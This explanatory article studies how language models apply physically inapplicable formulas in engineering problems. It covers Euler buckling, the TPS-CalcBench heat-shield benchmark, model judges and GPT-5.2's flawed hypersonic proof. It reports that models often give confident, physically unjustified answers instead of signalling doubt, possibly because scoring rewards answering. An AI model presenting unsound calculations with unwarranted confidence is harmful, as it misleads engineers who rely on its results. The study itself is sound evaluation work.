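# Physically Wrong Formulas from Language Models in Engineering Problems, and How the Error Varies with Model Capability

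## How an equation can be well formed and still physically wrong

Engineers and scientists use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to draft calculations. The model picks an equation, puts in the numbers and reports a result. Sometimes the equation is wrong for the physical situation, even though its symbols are in order, its units agree and the surrounding text expresses no doubt. False output is usually called hallucination, which Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, describes as "plausible yet nonfactual content". The term is too broad for engineering because people apply it both to an equation that exists in no theory and to a famous equation used in a situation it does not fit. These errors arise in different ways and take different checks to catch.

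In 2026, several research groups tested models for such errors in heat-shield design, atmospheric science and structural mechanics. In *TPS-CalcBench*, a test of heat-shield calculations for very fast aircraft and spacecraft, Zheng, Qiao and Huang (2026) argue that a plausible but physically unjustified answer is more dangerous than a refusal, because a wrong heating estimate can enter a design unnoticed.

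### Validity conditions

Most engineering formulas leave out effects assumed to be small, and they hold only where those effects really are small. For example, Stokes's law for the drag on a small sphere assumes slow flow and treats air as a continuous fluid. When a particle's size is close to the distance an air molecule travels between collisions, air stops behaving like a continuous fluid, so the drag is lower and the particle falls faster than the law predicts. In one example from *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (Ran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Stokes's law gives a settling speed of 4.16 micrometres per second, but the correct value is 7.16.

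A physical regime is a range of conditions (speed, size, temperature, load) in which one set of effects dominates and a given formula holds. The standard formula for a quantity is the one most textbooks give first, and it is valid only in its usual regime. An out-of-regime problem has stated conditions that make the standard formula invalid. It can look exactly like an ordinary exercise, with the same quantities in the same order, and differ only in one number that is past a boundary the text does not mention.

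### A steel column, worked in full

Leon, a civil engineer at Virginia Tech, introduces buckling by pressing down on a slender wooden ruler until it suddenly bows sideways. Long thin columns fail this way, and in the 1740s Leonhard Euler worked out the load at which it happens.

Take a column of length L whose ends can rotate but cannot move sideways, and suppose it has bowed by a small distance v at some height x. The load P now acts off the column's centreline and bends it further, with a moment Pv. The column resists with a moment equal to EI times its curvature. Here E is the elastic modulus, a measure of how stiff the material is, and I depends on the shape of the cross-section. Balancing the two moments gives the equation

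EI v″ + Pv = 0,

which has a sine wave as its solution. The smallest load that lets half a wave fit between the two ends is P = π²EI/L². Dividing by the cross-sectional area A turns the load into a stress:

σ = π²E/λ², where λ = L/r and r = √(I/A).

The number λ is the column's slenderness. A high value means a long thin column and a low value a stocky one.

The derivation sets the resisting moment equal to EI times the curvature, which is valid only while the steel is elastic, meaning that it springs back when the load is removed. At the yield stress, the steel begins to deform permanently and loses most of its stiffness. The final formula does not include this limit. Arora and Wang point out in *Design of Compression Members*, lecture notes from the University of Iowa, that Euler's load does not depend on the strength of the material.

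For a steel column with E = 200 GPa (200,000 MPa), a yield stress of 250 MPa and λ = 200, Euler's formula gives a buckling stress of π² × 200,000 / 200², or about 49 MPa. This is a sensible answer because it is about a fifth of the yield stress. For λ = 40, the formula gives about 1,234 MPa, nearly five times the yield stress. Even a safety factor of two would allow a stress of 617 MPa, about two and a half times yield.

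The slenderness at which the formula stops making sense follows from setting Euler's stress equal to the yield stress:

π²E/λ² = σ_yield, so λ = π√(E/σ_yield) = π√800 ≈ 89.

Below a slenderness ratio of 89, Euler's formula predicts a buckling stress that the steel can never reach. This limit is lower for a stronger steel. Leon does the same calculation for a yield stress of 50 ksi (about 345 MPa) and gets 75.6.

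In practice, Euler's formula becomes unreliable at slenderness values somewhat above that boundary. Real columns are slightly crooked, carry loads slightly off centre and contain stresses left over from manufacture, so they pass gradually from buckling to yielding as they get stockier. Pribe (2019), in *Lecture 42* of a Purdue University course, tells students to stop using Euler's formula once it predicts more than half the yield stress, which for this steel happens at a slenderness of about 126. Below that he uses J. B. Johnson's formula, which bends the curve down towards the yield stress. Arora and Wang teach the rule of the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC), which lowers Euler's value somewhat even for slender columns. Glasgow Caledonian University gives its students a working limit of about 100 and adds that some engineers use 80 and others 120. The figure of 89 also depends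 on a convention. The elastic law strictly ends at the proportional limit, but slides from National Taiwan University note that engineers often use the yield strength instead.

For the steel in this example, the formulas give these critical stresses in MPa:

| Slenderness λ | Euler | Pribe (Johnson below λ ≈ 126) | Arora and Wang (AISC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 49 | 49 | 43 |
| 100 | 197 | 171 | 147 |
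| 40 | 1,234 | 237 | 230 |

The middle row is in some ways more worrying. Anyone who remembers the yield stress will see that 1,234 MPa is absurd, but 197 MPa is below yield and looks fine. It is a third higher than the AISC value, which is unsafe because it overstates what the column can carry.

### Why a unit check finds nothing

Students learn the good habit of checking an equation by its units. If the two sides have different units, the equation is certainly wrong. But an equation can still be wrong when its dimensions match, as Kazarinoff warns in the engineering text *Dimensional Analysis*.

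In Euler's formula, π is a pure number, and so is λ, because it is one length divided by another. The right-hand side therefore has the units of E, which are units of stress. Both the 49 MPa and the 1,234 MPa pass the dimensional check. π²E/λ and π²E/λ³ would also pass, though both are wrong. The University of Central Florida's *Units and Measurement* makes the same point with a smaller error. Dimensional analysis can't catch the mistake in writing the area of a circle as 2πr², because the extra 2 has no dimensions. Correct units also don't show that a value is the intended quantity. The University of British Columbia's *Dimensional Analysis* notes that a result in metres per second could be the flight speed of a swallow rather than the speed of sound.

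This limitation matters more for regimes than for stray factors of two, because the numbers that determine whether a formula applies often have no units. A column's regime depends on λ, which is a ratio, and many other regime boundaries also depend on ratios. The Mach number, which is used to identify hypersonic flow, is a speed divided by the speed of sound, and the failure of Stokes's law depends on a particle's size divided by the distance between molecular collisions.

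Running the calculation as a computer program does not help either, because the program returns 1,234 with no error message. A comparison with something outside the formula can catch the mistake. An engineer can compare the answer with a physical bound such as the yield stress, which catches the mistake at λ = 40 but misses it at λ = 100. Comparing λ with the limiting value before starting catches it in both cases, but the engineer has to know that a limit exists.

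### Four kinds of error

The same steel column can illustrate four different mistakes.

- An arithmetic slip is a mistake in working out the right formula. The model correctly uses Euler's formula at λ = 200, misplaces a decimal point and reports 493 MPa.
- A formula selection error is the use of a real equation that does not apply to the problem. The model uses Euler's formula at λ = 40 and reports 1,234 MPa.
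- Fabrication is the statement of an equation, constant or rule that exists in no established theory. The model cites a "cubic slenderness law", π²E/λ³, and at λ = 40 reports a harmless-looking 31 MPa.
- Acceptance of an impossible premise is an answer to a question about a state that cannot exist. A problem says that a column of this steel carries 400 MPa and remains fully elastic, and the model works out that it shortens by 0.2 percent.

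Researchers classify these errors slightly differently. Zheng and colleagues put wrong formulas, arithmetic mistakes and fabricated physics in separate categories, alongside others for misread data, wrong units and impossible results. In *PRL-Bench*, a test built from recent research papers in theoretical physics, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) also separate badly chosen formulas from spurious ones, but they count spurious formulas as a type of derivation error, together with unjustified assumptions. Zheng and colleagues also describe domain hallucination (answering with the physics of an unrelated discipline) and context hallucination (using equations from the right broad field but the wrong part of it). By the definitions above, either could be a formula selection error or a fabrication, depending on whether the equation is real.

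*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) uses pairs of mechanics problems. In each pair, one problem is sound and the other has an impossible premise, created by changing one value or assumption. In one pair, the altered problem puts a beam under a load greater than the one that would collapse it.

Arithmetic slips are the easiest of the four to catch, because anyone who repeats the calculation gets a different number. They are also easy to prevent. When Zheng and colleagues gave two models a Python interpreter to use as a calculator, overall scores rose by 2.1 and 2.7 points out of 100, but the scores for choosing the right formula did not change. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) made every model write a program that computed the answer,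 so the computer did the arithmetic. Even the strongest models remained weak on problems whose conditions ruled out the familiar method.

Repeating the calculation does not reveal a formula selection error, because a second person who starts from the same formula gets the same 1,234 MPa. Looking the formula up falsely reassures the reader, because it is in every textbook on the subject. A fabricated equation is not in any book, but only a reader who knows the specialist literature well can be confident that it exists nowhere, and the people most likely to ask a model for a formula do not know that literature. When a problem has an impossible premise, every line of the solution may be correct. The fault is in the question, which someone checking the solution has no particular reason to examine. Users also cannot count on the model to warn them. One suggested reason is that developers score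 models in ways that reward an answer over an admission of doubt.

### Model tiers, thinking and model judges

Whether better models make fewer or milder errors of this kind depends on how "better" is defined. A model tier is a group of models with similar overall scores, and each study sets its own cutoffs. Zheng and colleagues put models that scored above 80 out of 100 on their test in a frontier tier, those between 62 and 80 in a strong tier, and those below 50 in a low tier. A company's product range is a different kind of ranking. OpenAI recommends gpt-6.2-astra for most reasoning work and offers gpt-6.1-terra and gpt-6-luna at lower cost.

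The heat-shield test sorts models into bands by their scores on the test itself, and choosing the right formula counts for more of that score than any other item. A model that often chooses the wrong formula therefore tends to land in a lower band, so a finding that lower bands choose wrongly more often partly follows from how the bands are defined. Sorting the models by their scores on a different test would avoid this.

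Thinking is a setting in which the model writes out extended reasoning before it answers. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, describes it as more time for breaking down a problem and trying different approaches, and lets users switch it on separately from "effort", which governs how thorough each response is. The same model can therefore behave differently depending on its settings. When OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 family, Raschka counted three sizes with five or six effort settings each in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, or at least fifteen configurations under one name. Thinking can change the result a good deal. On 46 textbook problems that Ran, Zhang and colleagues had altered so that the usual method failed, GPT-5.5 solved 78 percent with thinking off, and every frontier model they ran with thinking on solved 97 to 99 percent. Thinking did not consistently help the smaller open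 models in the same study.

According to *Adaptive thinking*, a page of Anthropic's technical documentation, Claude at low effort skips thinking on simple tasks. An out-of-regime problem can look like a simple task. The stocky column, for example, takes one line of arithmetic, so a hurried reader can misjudge whether it needs more thought.

A model judge is a language model that researchers use to grade another model's answer. Yang and Wang graded their numerical answers with a short program that compared each one with the correct value. Such a program cannot check the reasoning, and hiring experts to read thousands of solutions is expensive, so Zheng and colleagues used a Gemini model as the judge and gave it a reference solution and a marking scheme. They then had an expert mark 62 of the same answers. The judge and the expert agreed fairly well on whether the formula was right. They agreed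 least on whether the result was physically plausible, where the judge's scores were higher by 0.11 points on a scale from 0 to 2, a small bias in favour of answers that look right but are wrong.

### How often and how far

Frequency is how often a model makes an error, and severity is how far the error departs from the correct physics. People conflate the two when they call one model "worse" than another, but frequency and severity can vary differently with model capability.

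Suppose a weak model applies Euler's formula to every stocky column, and a strong model applies it to one in fifty. On the column where the strong model makes this mistake, both models give 1,234 MPa. If a model uses the standard formula and does the arithmetic correctly, the size of the error depends only on the problem. Using Euler's formula overstates the AISC value by a third at λ = 100 and by a factor of more than five at λ = 40.

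Ran, Zhang and colleagues measured the frequency and size of these errors separately. To measure frequency, they compared matched problems inside and outside a formula's valid range. Across 16 configurations of openly available models, accuracy was 13 to 57 percentage points lower outside the range. To measure size, they took 280 altered textbook problems and calculated what the original method would give if someone applied it anyway. The median result was 55 percent away from the correct answer. This figure describes the inapplicable methods, on problems chosen so that the two answers differed, so it doesn't measure how wrong any particular model was. It is indirectly relevant to models because, in the same 16 configurations, between 32 and 69 percent of the wrong answers outside the valid range were within 2 percent of the standard formula's value.

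Many of the wrong answers came from somewhere else, and their severity could well depend on the model. One model might use an equation from a neighbouring branch of fluid mechanics, while another might use one from an unrelated subject. Zheng and colleagues say that hallucination is most frequent in their low and middle tiers and that its severity is unrelated to tier. Both claims can be true, but the one about severity is much harder to establish because strong models make few of these errors to compare.

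## Heat-shield calculations: a benchmark that grades the choice of formula

A spacecraft re-entering the atmosphere, or an aircraft flying at more than five times the speed of sound, heats the air in front of it until its molecules vibrate, split apart and react. The thermal protection system (TPS) keeps that heat away from the rest of the vehicle. Engineers use computer simulations for detailed design, but they use published formulas and a calculator to make first estimates and check later ones. In April 2026, Zheng and colleagues released TPS-CalcBench to test how well language models do these hand calculations.

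A typical task is to find the heating rate at the stagnation point, the spot on the nose where the oncoming air comes to rest. The usual formula is the Fay–Riddell correlation, which takes seven inputs. Before using it, an engineer has to confirm that the flow is hypersonic and correct for chemical reactions in the thin layer of air next to the surface. The engineer also has to decide whether the wall is catalytic, meaning that it helps atoms from split molecules recombine, which releases extra heat. A mistake in any of these steps can still produce a plausible heating rate.

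### 420 problems from one textbook

All the problems come from Anderson's graduate textbook *Hypersonic and High-Temperature Gas Dynamics*. An automatic search of the book produced 4,560 candidates, many of which were duplicates, garbled scans or passages that were not problems. After several rounds of filtering and expert review, 420 remained. A person can solve each one with formulas and at most a few iterations, because Zheng and colleagues excluded problems that need simulation software.

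The problems fall into four difficulty levels. The 170 easiest need one substitution into a formula, the next 120 chain together several intermediate results, 80 combine different areas of physics, and the 50 hardest need iterative or coupled solutions.

The problems also fall into eight domains:

| Domain | Problems | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Newtonian theory | 100 | pressure on a surface, from its angle to the flow |
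| Boundary layers | 70 | the thin layer of slowed air next to a surface |
| Aerothermal heating | 70 | heat flowing into the vehicle |
| Shock relations | 50 | changes in the air across a shock wave |
| Nonequilibrium flow | 40 | air whose chemistry has not had time to settle |
| Viscous interaction | 30 | a thick boundary layer that pushes the outer flow aside and changes the pressure |
| Chemical equilibrium | 30 | the composition of hot air once its reactions balance |
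| Radiation | 30 | heat that the hot gas emits and absorbs as light |

Filtering faulty problems out of an earlier set of 810 raised the scores of the models that Zheng and colleagues compared by 1.6 to 6.6 points out of 100, and moved GPT-5.1 from fourth place to second. A gap of two or three points between models therefore means little. The problems also came from a Chinese translation of the book, which could favour models that trained on more Chinese text.

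### Two grades for each answer

A right number can come from a wrong method, and a sound method can end in a slip, so Zheng and colleagues grade the number and the reasoning separately. For the number, they calculate the relative error:

relative error = |answer − reference| / |reference|

An answer earns full credit if its error is below 1 percent, 0.7 if the error is 1 to 10 percent, 0.3 if it is 10 to 50 percent, and nothing if it is larger. Units are checked separately, and a wrong unit does not lower the credit for the number. An answer from Euler's formula for the column with a slenderness of 100 would still earn 0.3, since the formula overstates the AISC stress by about a third.

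For the reasoning, a model judge marks eight items. Each gets 0 (absent or wrong), 1 (partly right) or 2 (fully right).

| Item | Weight |
|---|---|
| Choice of formula | 0.20 |
| Reading of the given values | 0.15 |
| Consistent units | 0.15 |
| Accuracy of the calculation | 0.15 |
| Physical plausibility | 0.10 |
| Interpretation of the result | 0.10 |
| Clarity of presentation | 0.10 |
| Stated and justified assumptions | 0.05 |

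The score for one answer is

S = 100 × Σ wᵢ(sᵢ/2),

where sᵢ is the mark for item i and wᵢ is its weight. A model's composite score is the average of S over the answers that the judge managed to grade. The relative error does not enter this average. A wrong number lowers the composite only if the judge takes marks off for it, mainly under calculation and plausibility.

Choice of formula has the largest weight because no later step can repair a wrong governing equation. Even so, a solution with full marks for everything else still scores 80 out of 100 if it uses the wrong equation, and 90 if it uses the right family of equations but the wrong variant. In practice, the judge may take marks off elsewhere too. In one case study, GPT-5.2 used a theory for the wrong speed range and scored only 20.

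This matters for the study's estimate of how often models give the right answer for the wrong reasons. Zheng and colleagues call an answer "outcome-high" if the number is within 10 percent of the reference, and "process-high" if the rubric score is at least 70. Between 9.5 and 14.3 percent of each model's items are outcome-high but not process-high. Zheng and colleagues describe these as correct numbers reached through physically unjustified reasoning, which they call the most dangerous kind of failure in engineering use.

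But a correct number from the wrong equation can score 80, which puts it among the well-reasoned answers. Conversely, an answer with the correct formula and number scores 67.5 and counts as poorly reasoned if it states no assumptions, doesn't interpret the result, is badly presented and gets half marks for units. The true share of right answers from inapplicable formulas could therefore be higher or lower than the published one. Counting answers with a good number and a zero for choice of formula would measure it directly.

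The percentages are also hard to compare between models because they depend on how often each model got the number right. The lowest, 9.5 percent, is for Gemini 3 Flash, the weakest of the six models in that analysis, which got only about 24 percent of the numbers right. Of those right answers, 40 percent came with poor reasoning (a rubric score below 70), compared with 16 percent for GPT-5.2.

### How reliable the judge is

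The judge, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, did badly in an early trial on three sample problems. Its marks came to 92.4 out of 100, compared with 65.1 from the human expert. The published table for this trial wrongly lists an average human mark of 2.22 for clarity, although the scale ends at 2.

Zheng and colleagues improved the judge's instructions and marking examples before comparing its marks with the expert's on a larger set of 62 answers. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Kappa was 0.75 overall and 0.78 for choice of formula. The judge and the expert also ranked the six models in the sample in nearly the same order. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a model's composite score could still be off by 3 to 5 points.

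This is reasonable agreement, but the sample is small. The judge graded roughly 4,500 answers from 12 models, and the expert checked between 1 and 2 percent of them, though Zheng and colleagues describe the sample as about 15 percent of the test set. On seven of the 62 answers in the sample, the judge and the expert gave opposite marks, 0 and 2, for at least one item, and a third reviewer had to decide. Only one expert marked the full sample, so there is no measure of how often two experts would have disagreed. *PhysElite* (2026), a test of olympiad-level physics, checked its grading more thoroughly. It compared the average scores of three judge models with expert grades for 800 answers, and a second expert graded 400 of these.

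Giving a judge the reference solution helps, but it also makes the judge depend on it. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had five models mark answers to 1,151 school and university physics questions. Gemini 3 Pro's marks differed from the human ones by an average of 9.2 percent of the available marks with no solution, 7.0 percent with the correct solution, and 21.6 percent with a deliberately corrupted one, even though the corruptions were as crude as a flipped sign or a factor of ten. If one of the 420 reference solutions in the heat-shield test is wrong, the judge is likely to mark down every model that solved that problem correctly.

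Fluent reasoning can also mislead a judge. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that weak judges often overrate wrong answers that come with it, and that strong judges are still vulnerable to high-quality but misleading reasoning. A tidy derivation from the wrong physical regime fits that description. Here the reference solution probably protects the judge, because it shows which theory the problem needs.

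### Scores and error labels

Zheng and colleagues ranked 12 models and excluded six others because of technical failures or too few usable answers. These are some of the results:

| Model | Composite score | Number within 1% | Number off by 50% or more, or missing | Choice of formula (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.85 | 51.9% | 9.3% | 1.86 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.18 | 48.1% | 14.0% | 1.75 |
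| GLM-5 | 79.82 | 47.1% | 9.8% | 1.81 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79.22 | 43.1% | 18.8% | 1.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.66 | 41.9% | 19.3% | 1.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.75 | 33.6% | 23.3% | 1.61 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.00 | 9.8% | 52.1% | 1.11 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 12.85 | 0.0% | 85.7% | not reported |

All of these models now have successors, which may do considerably better. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026), and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the model of that name as the company's most capable for technical work.

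Gemini 3 Flash's composite score of 42.0 is inconsistent with its average marks on the eight items, which give 59.2 by the rubric formula. The composite also includes answers for which only a total score survived, but even if all of those had scored zero, the average would be about 46. The discrepancy affects the model tiers, because 42.0 is in the low tier and 59.2 is in the gap between the low and strong tiers.

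Not every model scored lower on harder problems. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 81.8 on the easiest level to 58.4 on the hardest, but GPT-5.2 rose from 93.5 to 98.0. Zheng and colleagues attribute the increase partly to a group of hard derivation problems for which the GPT models wrote well-structured reasoning and received high marks on every item.

The judge also labelled the errors it found. Choice of formula was the most common label, at about 18 percent of the total. Hallucination, including domain and context hallucination, made up about 14 percent. Missing derivations and physics from a mismatched domain made up about 9 percent each. The categories overlap, because a real equation from the wrong discipline is also a wrong choice of formula.

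These are percentages of labels, so they don't give the share of answers with a wrong formula. The label behind the 18 percent applies equally to a numerically close answer and to one that is wrong by a factor of ten, so the figure doesn't support Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that models reach many close answers through incorrect equations.

Many labels are also missing because the judge's output had a length limit. When a judgement exceeded it, the total score was kept but the list of errors was lost. Across the six models with published counts, this happened in 39 percent of judgements, from 22 percent for Gemini 3 Flash to 46 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. The remaining labels therefore overrepresent the errors of Gemini 3 Flash, which had the weakest results of the six.

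Zheng and colleagues published seven models' average marks on every rubric item, which gives another way to check whether choice of formula is the main weakness. Six of the seven did slightly better on choice of formula than on accuracy of calculation, and all seven did worst on stating their assumptions. Every model except GLM-5 still lost more points on choice of formula than on any other item, but this is partly because that item has the largest weight. Choice of formula looks like one weakness among several for the stronger models. The weakness is much more pronounced in Gemini 3 Flash, which often organised a calculation sensibly around the wrong equation.

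### What a calculator and a formula sheet changed

To find out whether the problem was arithmetic or knowledge of formulas, Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 two kinds of help, one of them a calculator. The calculator raised the share of numbers within 1 percent of the reference by almost five percentage points for each model, but it improved the composite scores only slightly and the choice of formula not at all.

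In a separate run, each model received a one-page sheet with the 20 formulas that the benchmark's problems use most often. GPT-5.2's composite score rose by 2.3 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 5.0. Their average marks for choice of formula rose by 0.05 and 0.12 on the 2-point scale. The composite gains are no larger than the uncertainty in those scores, but the same judge graded the runs with and without the sheet, so a constant bias would cancel out.

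Zheng and colleagues interpret the larger gain for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a sign that weaker models have bigger gaps in their knowledge of formulas. That is probably true in absolute terms, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had more room to improve, since its mark for choice of formula started 0.39 below the maximum, compared with 0.14 for GPT-5.2. The sheet recovered about a third of the missing marks for each model.

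The remaining two thirds could mean that the right formula was not among the 20, or that it was listed and the model chose another. A longer list would help if the formula was missing, but if the model passed over it, the model needs to know when each formula applies. Zheng and colleagues later tried a much larger collection of equations that included the conditions for using each one.

### Do scores depend on how common a formula is?

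GPT-5.2 averaged 93.1 on Newtonian theory and 12.0 on viscous interaction. The length of the formulas does not obviously explain the gap, because both kinds of problem reduce to algebraic expressions. The basic result of Newtonian theory, for example, is that a surface at an angle θ to the flow has a pressure coefficient of 2 sin²θ.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from training text. Newtonian and shock formulas appear in many public textbooks and lecture notes, while viscous interaction is mostly in specialist references, so training text contains far fewer examples of it. This explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from the scores and did not count how often any of the formulas appear in a training corpus.

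Some of their own results fit the explanation poorly. GPT-5.2 averaged 100 on radiation, which is hardly a more common engineering topic than shock waves. Astrophysics and climate science courses also teach radiative transfer, which may explain the score, but without a count of how often each topic appears, one could find a reason of this kind for almost any score. GLM-5 averaged 10.0 on nonequilibrium flow, a domain in which GPT-5.2 scored above 50, so the rarity of the subject can't fully explain the scores unless the two models trained on very different text. Zheng and colleagues also write that Newtonian theory averages 86 to 93 across all models. This cannot be true of MiniMax-M2.5, because an average of 86 on those 100 problems would by itself bring its composite to about 20, and its composite was 12.98.

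The score of 12.0 on viscous interaction may have other causes. The benchmark has only 30 problems on the topic, and Zheng and colleagues warn that estimates for single domains are imprecise. Textbooks give different formulas for strong and weak interaction, so a model may have learned both and used the wrong one. Faulty reference solutions could also lower the score, although experts reviewed every solution.

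Researchers who did count documents have found that models recall facts better when those facts appear more often in the training text. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports that nanochat, a model whose training text is public, was more than twice as accurate on questions with frequent answers as on questions with rare ones.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, asked 32 models to recall the reported answers to questions about obscure facts on which web pages disagree. Some pages, for instance, give Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. The largest models rarely failed completely. GPT-5.5 gave no correct answer, or included a wrong one, on 2.65 percent of the questions, but on another 47 percent it gave only one of the two accounts. Models were more likely to give both when more documents supported the less common account.

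These were questions about dates, prices and similar facts, so they are only indirect evidence about engineering. But choosing between a standard formula and its replacement in an unusual regime is a similar problem. If models handle formulas the same way, a strong model may have learned both and still give the one it has seen more often. The total amount of text about a subject would then matter less than how often that text includes the exception.

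Calculations also require a model to apply what it recalls, and this seems to depend on training text differently than recall does. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimated how strongly each of 5 million training documents influenced the answers of two models. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55 percent of factual questions for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger one, but they almost never contained the answer to simple mathematics problems. For those problems, the influential documents often showed how to do the same kind of calculation with other numbers.

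The mathematics in that study was much easier than hypersonics, covering two-step arithmetic, slopes and linear equations, and both models are now old. Still, the result suggests that researchers testing the explanation would need to count both how often a viscous interaction formula appears in training text and how many worked examples show someone checking the flow conditions to choose a formula.

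## Two failed derivations, and the claim that severity is unrelated to tier

Zheng and colleagues base their claim that the severity of hallucination is unrelated to model tier on two problems from the heat-shield test. In each problem the model has to derive a result instead of calculating a number, so its score depends on the judge's marks for reasoning. The paper prints excerpts from the answers of three models, with these scores out of 100:

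| Model | Tier | Mach number proof | Porous-wall condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | frontier | 20 | 100 |
| GLM-5 | strong | 100 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | strong | 90 | 20 |

### A proof that uses the wrong theory

Aerodynamicists describe the pressure on a surface by the pressure coefficient, which is the rise in pressure divided by the dynamic pressure of the oncoming air. FOSSEE's *Elements of Hypersonic Flow*, a set of worked textbook examples, uses it in this form:

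Cp = (2/γM²)(p/p∞ − 1)

M is the Mach number, p is the surface pressure, p∞ is the pressure of the undisturbed air, and γ is a property of the gas, about 1.4 for ordinary air. At very high Mach numbers, the surface pressure grows almost in proportion to M², so Cp becomes nearly constant. The models had to prove this principle, which NPTEL, an Indian programme of online engineering courses, calls the Mach number independence principle and also applies to lift and wave drag.

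The standard proof starts from the oblique shock, a thin front in the air that leans back over the surface at an angle s to the flow. The pressure rises across it by the ratio

p/p∞ = 1 + (2γ/(γ + 1))(M² sin²s − 1).

Putting this into the definition of Cp gives

Cp = (4/(γ + 1))(sin²s − 1/M²).

As M grows, the term 1/M² approaches zero and the shock angle s approaches a value that depends only on γ and the slope of the surface. The lift and wave drag coefficients come from adding up Cp over the whole body, so they also approach fixed values.

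GPT-5.2 started from linearized supersonic theory instead. The Swiss scientist Jakob Ackeret first published it in 1925, according to *Thin Wings in Two‐dimensional Flow*, a textbook chapter that recommends it for thin wings at small angles and fairly low supersonic speeds. The theory replaces shocks with weak pressure waves called Mach waves. It treats the body as such a slight disturbance that a single linear equation describes the flow:

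(M² − 1)φ_xx − φ_yy − φ_zz = 0,

where x runs along the flow, and the slope of φ in any direction gives the disturbance to the air's velocity in that direction. GPT-5.2 stretched the two sideways coordinates by the factor β = √(M² − 1), so that y′ = βy and z′ = βz. The Mach number then divides out:

φ_xx − φ_y′y′ − φ_z′z′ = 0.

From this it concluded that the pressure coefficient does not depend on Mach number.

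The algebra is correct, but stretching the coordinates only moves the Mach number somewhere else. Air cannot pass through a solid surface, so next to a surface with a small slope θ the air must move sideways at V∞θ, where V∞ is the speed of the oncoming flow. In the original coordinates this condition is φ_y = V∞θ. In the stretched ones it is φ_y′ = V∞θ/β, which contains the Mach number. On a flat surface the solution depends only on x − y′, so φ_x = −φ_y′. The theory's formula for pressure, Cp = −2φ_x/V∞, then gives

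Cp = 2θ/β = 2θ/√(M² − 1).

This falls towards zero as the Mach number rises. Zheng and colleagues title the case "Correct Mathematics, Wrong Physical Regime", which slightly overstates how much GPT-5.2 got right. Its conclusion does not follow even within the theory it chose, because an equation that does not contain the Mach number can still have a solution that depends on it. The limit of zero does not contain the Mach number either, but this does not support the conclusion, because the true limit is not zero and a quantity that halves each time the speed doubles is not independent of speed.

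For a flat surface at 10° to the flow, with γ = 1.4, the two theories give these pressure coefficients:

| Mach number | Linearized theory | Oblique-shock relations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.202 | 0.252 |
| 5 | 0.071 | 0.117 |
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.087 |
| 20 | 0.017 | 0.076 |
| limit as M grows | 0 | 0.072 |

The right-hand column is exact for a frictionless gas that does not react. Real air reacts at Mach 20, which would change the values somewhat. Newtonian theory (2 sin²θ) gives 0.060 at every speed. At Mach 20 that is about a fifth below the shock value, while linearized theory is more than three quarters below it. Newtonian theory's gap is expected because the theory is the limit in which M goes to infinity and γ also goes to 1 (Mason, 2016, *Hypersonic Aerodynamics*).

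The geometry of the waves shows why linearized theory breaks down. A Mach wave lies at an angle of arcsin(1/M) to the flow, which is 30° at Mach 2 but only 2.9° at Mach 20. At Mach 20, a surface that rises at 10° would cut through the wave that is supposed to lie in front of it. The real shock is at 12.7°. According to Van Dyke's *A Study of Hypersonic Small-Disturbance Theory*, a report for NASA's predecessor, linearized theory is adequate while the slope of the body is small compared with the slope of the Mach wave, which means that βθ must be much less than 1. For the 10° surface, βθ is 0.3 at Mach 2 and 3.5 at Mach 20.

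Van Dyke adds that linearized theory would work at any given Mach number for a thin enough body, although such thin bodies do not occur in practice. But the principle concerns a fixed body at ever higher speeds, for which βθ grows without limit. The linearized theory in GPT-5.2's proof is therefore certain to fail in the limit the question was about.

Mason compares the two theories in a practical case, the tail fin of the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft that reached Mach 6.7 in 1967. When the aircraft slips sideways by a small angle b, one face of the wedge-shaped fin turns further into the wind and the other turns away, and the difference in pressure pushes the tail back into line. Linearized theory gives a difference of 4b/√(M² − 1). The wedge angle cancels out, so a thicker fin would not help, and the restoring force fades as the speed rises. Newtonian theory gives 2 sin 2θ sin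 2b, where θ is half the wedge angle. This result does not depend on the Mach number, and a thicker wedge increases it greatly. Experiments agreed with the Newtonian result, and Mason credits the wedge-shaped fin with saving the X-15 programme.

A test that checks only the final answer would detect none of this. The question states the result to be proved, so every model ends with the same sentence regardless of the steps before it.

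### The answer that scored 100

GLM-5 used a suitable framework for this problem. For thin bodies at hypersonic speed, the pressure coefficient has the form

Cp = (1/M²) f(K), where K = Mθ.

The excerpt then states that f(K) tends to 2 sin²θ as M grows, and that Cp is therefore independent of Mach number. As printed, this is wrong, because if f(K) tends to 2 sin²θ, then Cp tends to 2 sin²θ/M², which goes to zero even faster than the Cp from GPT-5.2's theory. For the 10° surface at Mach 20, this expression gives a Cp of 0.00015, less than a hundredth of the value from linearized theory.

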